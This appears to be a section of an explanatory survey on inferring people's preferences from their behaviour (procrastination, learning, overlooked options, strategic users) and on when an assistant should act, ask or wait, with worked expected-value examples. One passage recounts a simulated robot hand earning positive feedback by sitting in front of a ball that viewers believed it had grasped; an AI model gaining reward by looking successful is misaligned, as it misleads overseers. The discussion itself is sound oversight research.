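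People also put off work they care a great deal about. Suppose tomorrow's work seems half as unpleasant to Alice as today's. Every day she would rather start tomorrow, until the last day, when she can't delay any longer and the reward is worth the effort.

Steinhardt and Evans simulated two learners. One modelled Alice as rational apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, it assigned a very high probability to the paper being worth less to her than the effort. When she finished on the final day, it attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returned roughly to its starting point. The other learner allowed for Alice discounting the future in this way, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring. A travel assistant could make the first learner's mistake with someone who leaves a proposal unanswered for a week and books on the last day.

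Adding the right bias to the model doesn't always solve the problem. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that when someone discounts the future like Alice, their behaviour does not in general provide enough information about their rewards to work out what would be best for them.

Biases can also help a learner infer preferences if it models them correctly. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a small grid with two rewards and a hole. A far-sighted person always walks round the hole to the larger reward, so their route may be the same whether or not they value the smaller one. A short-sighted person goes for the smaller reward whenever it is worth something to them.

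#### People who are still learning

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, similarly found that people's choices can reveal more about their preferences when they don't yet know how something works. Suppose two buttons each give an apple or a banana at random. Someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so their choices don't show which fruit they like. But someone who doesn't know this and gets an apple tends to press the same button again if they like apples, and the other one if they don't.

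The benefit disappears if the learner mistakes a beginner for an expert. In simulations with 25 possible reward functions, the learner initially gave the correct one a probability of 4%. When it assumed that the simulated person's behaviour was fixed, although that person was still learning, 181 demonstrations barely raised that probability. The earliest demonstrations misled it most. Giles and Chan see this as a good reason to let people practise before collecting data. An assistant could give little weight to a new user's first pauses, which may have more to do with an unfamiliar screen than with the plan.

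#### Options the person never considered

Besides the random sets of options described earlier, Freedman and colleagues tested one realistic error. A person demonstrated a route across a grid with lava and a square labelled as the goal. The person considered only routes that ended at the goal, since "goal" usually means the end. The robot treated the goal as one feature among several and assumed that the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal.

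The person chose the best route they could think of, which was long and crossed some lava. The robot concluded that they had deliberately rejected the lava-free route, and acting on that conclusion reduced the true reward by 0.67. Likewise, an employee who thinks a work trip is compulsory may accept a bad plan because it is the least bad. An assistant that assumes the employee could have stayed at home will conclude that they like the plan.

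Freedman and colleagues suggest listing too many options rather than too few, because the worst errors they found came with incomplete lists. They also propose that robots check with the person when a combination of options and choices is unlikely.

#### False beliefs about what the system did

People may also give feedback on something that didn't happen. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People judging it from video sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they thought it had grasped the ball.

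Lang and Forré propose crediting feedback to the behaviour that people believed they saw. In their model, a person's feedback is the sum, over all features of the behaviour, of

how strongly the person believes the feature is present × how much they value it.

Suppose someone gives the misleading video a score of 1. The hand is near the ball but has not grasped it, so a learner that looks only at what happened will conclude that being near is worth 1. A learner that knows the person believed both features were present can infer only that

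value of being near + value of grasping = 1.

That equation has many solutions. If the person also gives 0 to a clip in which they can see the hand near the ball but not grasping it, then being near is worth 0 and grasping is worth 1. In general, the ambiguity disappears when the person's beliefs across all the clips cover the combinations of features that can occur.

This requires the learner to know what people believed. Lang and Forré suggest approximating those beliefs with large pretrained models, but their work is theoretical and does not test this. When the reward is known, the learner can instead infer beliefs from behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a study of professional tennis players that assumed a server wants only to win the game. This let the researchers use the players' serves to estimate how the players thought each way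 of serving affected their chances. Without that assumption, an unusual serve could reflect either an unusual belief or an unusual preference.

### People who know the system is watching

Signals can also change meaning because people find out how a system uses them. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen and colleagues built a music player and varied what they told listeners about its recommendation algorithm and how the listeners' actions would affect later songs. In a survey after the experiment, nearly half the participants said they adapt their behaviour to shape recommendations in everyday life. Some said they ignore content they like so that they won't get too much of it later. These are self-reports, so they don't show how often anyone does this.

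Suppose a listener normally clicks on 50% of the songs they like and 10% of those they don't. If they ignore a song, the log-likelihood ratio for liking it is log(0.5/0.9) = −0.59, which is evidence of dislike. Now suppose the listener enjoys an occasional sea shanty but doesn't want a feed full of them, and clicks on only 5% of the shanties they like. For shanties, the ratio is log(0.95/0.9) = +0.05, so ignoring one is no longer evidence of dislike.

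People could easily use pauses in the same way. In the earlier example, a long pause over a simple plan had a probability of 0.6 if the person disliked the plan and 0.2 if they liked it. If the assistant responds to every long pause by looking for something cheaper, people will have a reason to pause over plans they like. Once they do so 60% of the time, the correct log-likelihood ratio is zero. An assistant that still uses the old value of −1.10 will keep raising the probability of dislike from 0.30 to 0.56 after every pause, even though its own responses have made pauses uninformative.

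People who know the rule could also make a pause more informative, for instance by agreeing that five seconds of silence means "keep looking" and then pausing deliberately to signal it. A visible control such as "show me fewer of these" might give people less reason to disguise what they like.

### Acting, waiting and asking

An assistant that can't tell what a pause means still has to decide whether to act, ask or wait. *Interpretive Proactivity* (Wang and Kuang, 2026) traces the standard method to Eric Horvitz, who proposed in 1999 that a system should choose according to the expected value of each option. His program LookOut read emails, inferred when someone might want to schedule a meeting, and offered to create the appointment.

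Suppose that booking a plan gains 10 if the person likes it and loses 20 if they don't. Waiting, which means leaving the plan unbooked, is worth 0. Asking costs 1 because it interrupts the person, and for now we assume that the answer is always right, so the assistant books only plans the person likes. If d is the probability that the person dislikes the plan, the expected values are

act: 10 × (1 − d) − 20 × d = 10 − 30d

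wait: 0

ask: 10 × (1 − d) − 1 = 9 − 10d.

Asking beats acting when d is above 0.05, and it beats waiting when d is below 0.9. The assistant should ask anywhere between those two values. The same long pause earlier gave a probability of dislike of 0.56 for a simple plan and 0.29 for a complex one, and both are well inside the range:

| Probability of dislike | Act | Wait | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
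| 0.56 | −6.8 | 0 | 3.4 |
| 0.29 | 1.3 | 0 | 6.1 |

If the assistant could not ask, it would book the complex plan instead of the simple one. Since it can ask, interpreting the pause doesn't change what it does here, because it would also have asked at the starting probability of 0.30.

Asking also gives some protection against misreading the direction of the evidence. Suppose a pause over a simple plan is evidence of dislike, as before, but the assistant treats it as equally strong evidence of liking. One pause lowers its probability of dislike from 0.30 to 0.125, and it still asks. After a second pause over a similar plan, its estimate falls to 0.045 and it books without asking. If the pauses are independent, the correct probability is 0.79, and booking has an expected value of about −14. The protection therefore lasts only until misread signals move the estimate out of the range where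 asking is best.

#### What changes the decision

The range of d in which the assistant should ask depends on the penalties and on how accurate the answers are. If asking carries a penalty of c and answers are always right, the range runs from c/20 to 1 − c/10. It shrinks as c rises and disappears when c reaches about 6.7.

People also give wrong answers. In the first example of an "ok", 90% of people who wanted a plan said yes, and so did 30% of those who didn't. With those rates, asking is worth

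0.9 × 10 × (1 − d) − 0.3 × 20 × d − 1 = 8 − 15d.

The next table changes one thing at a time.

| Situation | Ask if d is between | Decision at 0.29 | Decision at 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.05 and 0.90 | Ask | Ask |
| Asking costs 5 | 0.25 and 0.50 | Ask | Wait |
| Asking costs 7 | Never ask | Act | Wait |
| Some people say "yes" out of politeness | 0.13 and 0.53 | Ask | Wait |
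| A wrong booking loses only 2 | 0.50 and 0.90 | Act | Ask |

Interpreting the pause matters in the last four rows because 0.29 and 0.56 lead to different decisions. So an assistant most needs to understand pauses when questions are burdensome or people are reluctant to answer honestly. It may get better answers by changing the question. For example, "Would you prefer this hotel or that one?" lets a polite person express a preference without refusing anything.

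The last row might describe a booking that the person can cancel for a small fee. The assistant can act more often when its mistakes do little harm, but it still has to tell people that it has booked something and how to cancel it.

These calculations count only the current plan, but an answer also shows what the pause before it meant, which can help the assistant interpret later pauses. At d = 0.03, booking is worth 9.1 and asking 8.7, so the assistant should still ask if it expects the answer to improve its later decisions by more than 0.4 in total. This is a reason to ask more questions early on, while the assistant knows little about the person.

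#### Decisions at typing speed

Some systems make decisions too often to ask the user each time. Wang and Kuang extend Horvitz's framework to autocorrect and to keyboards that detect which language someone is typing in. These systems make the same kind of choice thousands of times in a session, each within tens of milliseconds, and put their interpretation straight into the text. Users can ignore an unwanted suggestion, but they have to notice, delete and retype a wrong interpretation.

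Suppose a correct replacement gains 1 and a question costs 2. Asking can never be worthwhile, so the system has to choose between replacing the word and leaving it alone. If r is the cost of repairing a mistake, it should replace the word only when the probability of being wrong is below

1 / (1 + r).

The limit is 25% for a single misspelt word (r = 3) and 5% for a whole phrase in the wrong language (r = 19), so in the second case the system should wait for more context before it commits. Wang and Kuang argue that the severity of errors should drive most other design choices in such systems, but their position paper does not measure it.

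Showing uncertainty takes less effort from people than asking them, but it can have drawbacks. Wang and Kuang cite earlier work on keyboards that mark doubtful guesses. People caught more of the marked mistakes but missed more of the unmarked ones, so the overall gain could be close to zero. Wang and Kuang suggest giving people an easy way to reinterpret a stretch of text, such as switching it to the other language without retyping.

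A voice assistant similarly can't ask "Have you finished?" after every silence. It can limit the effects of its mistakes by stopping as soon as the person speaks again, and by checking the whole plan with them once before booking.
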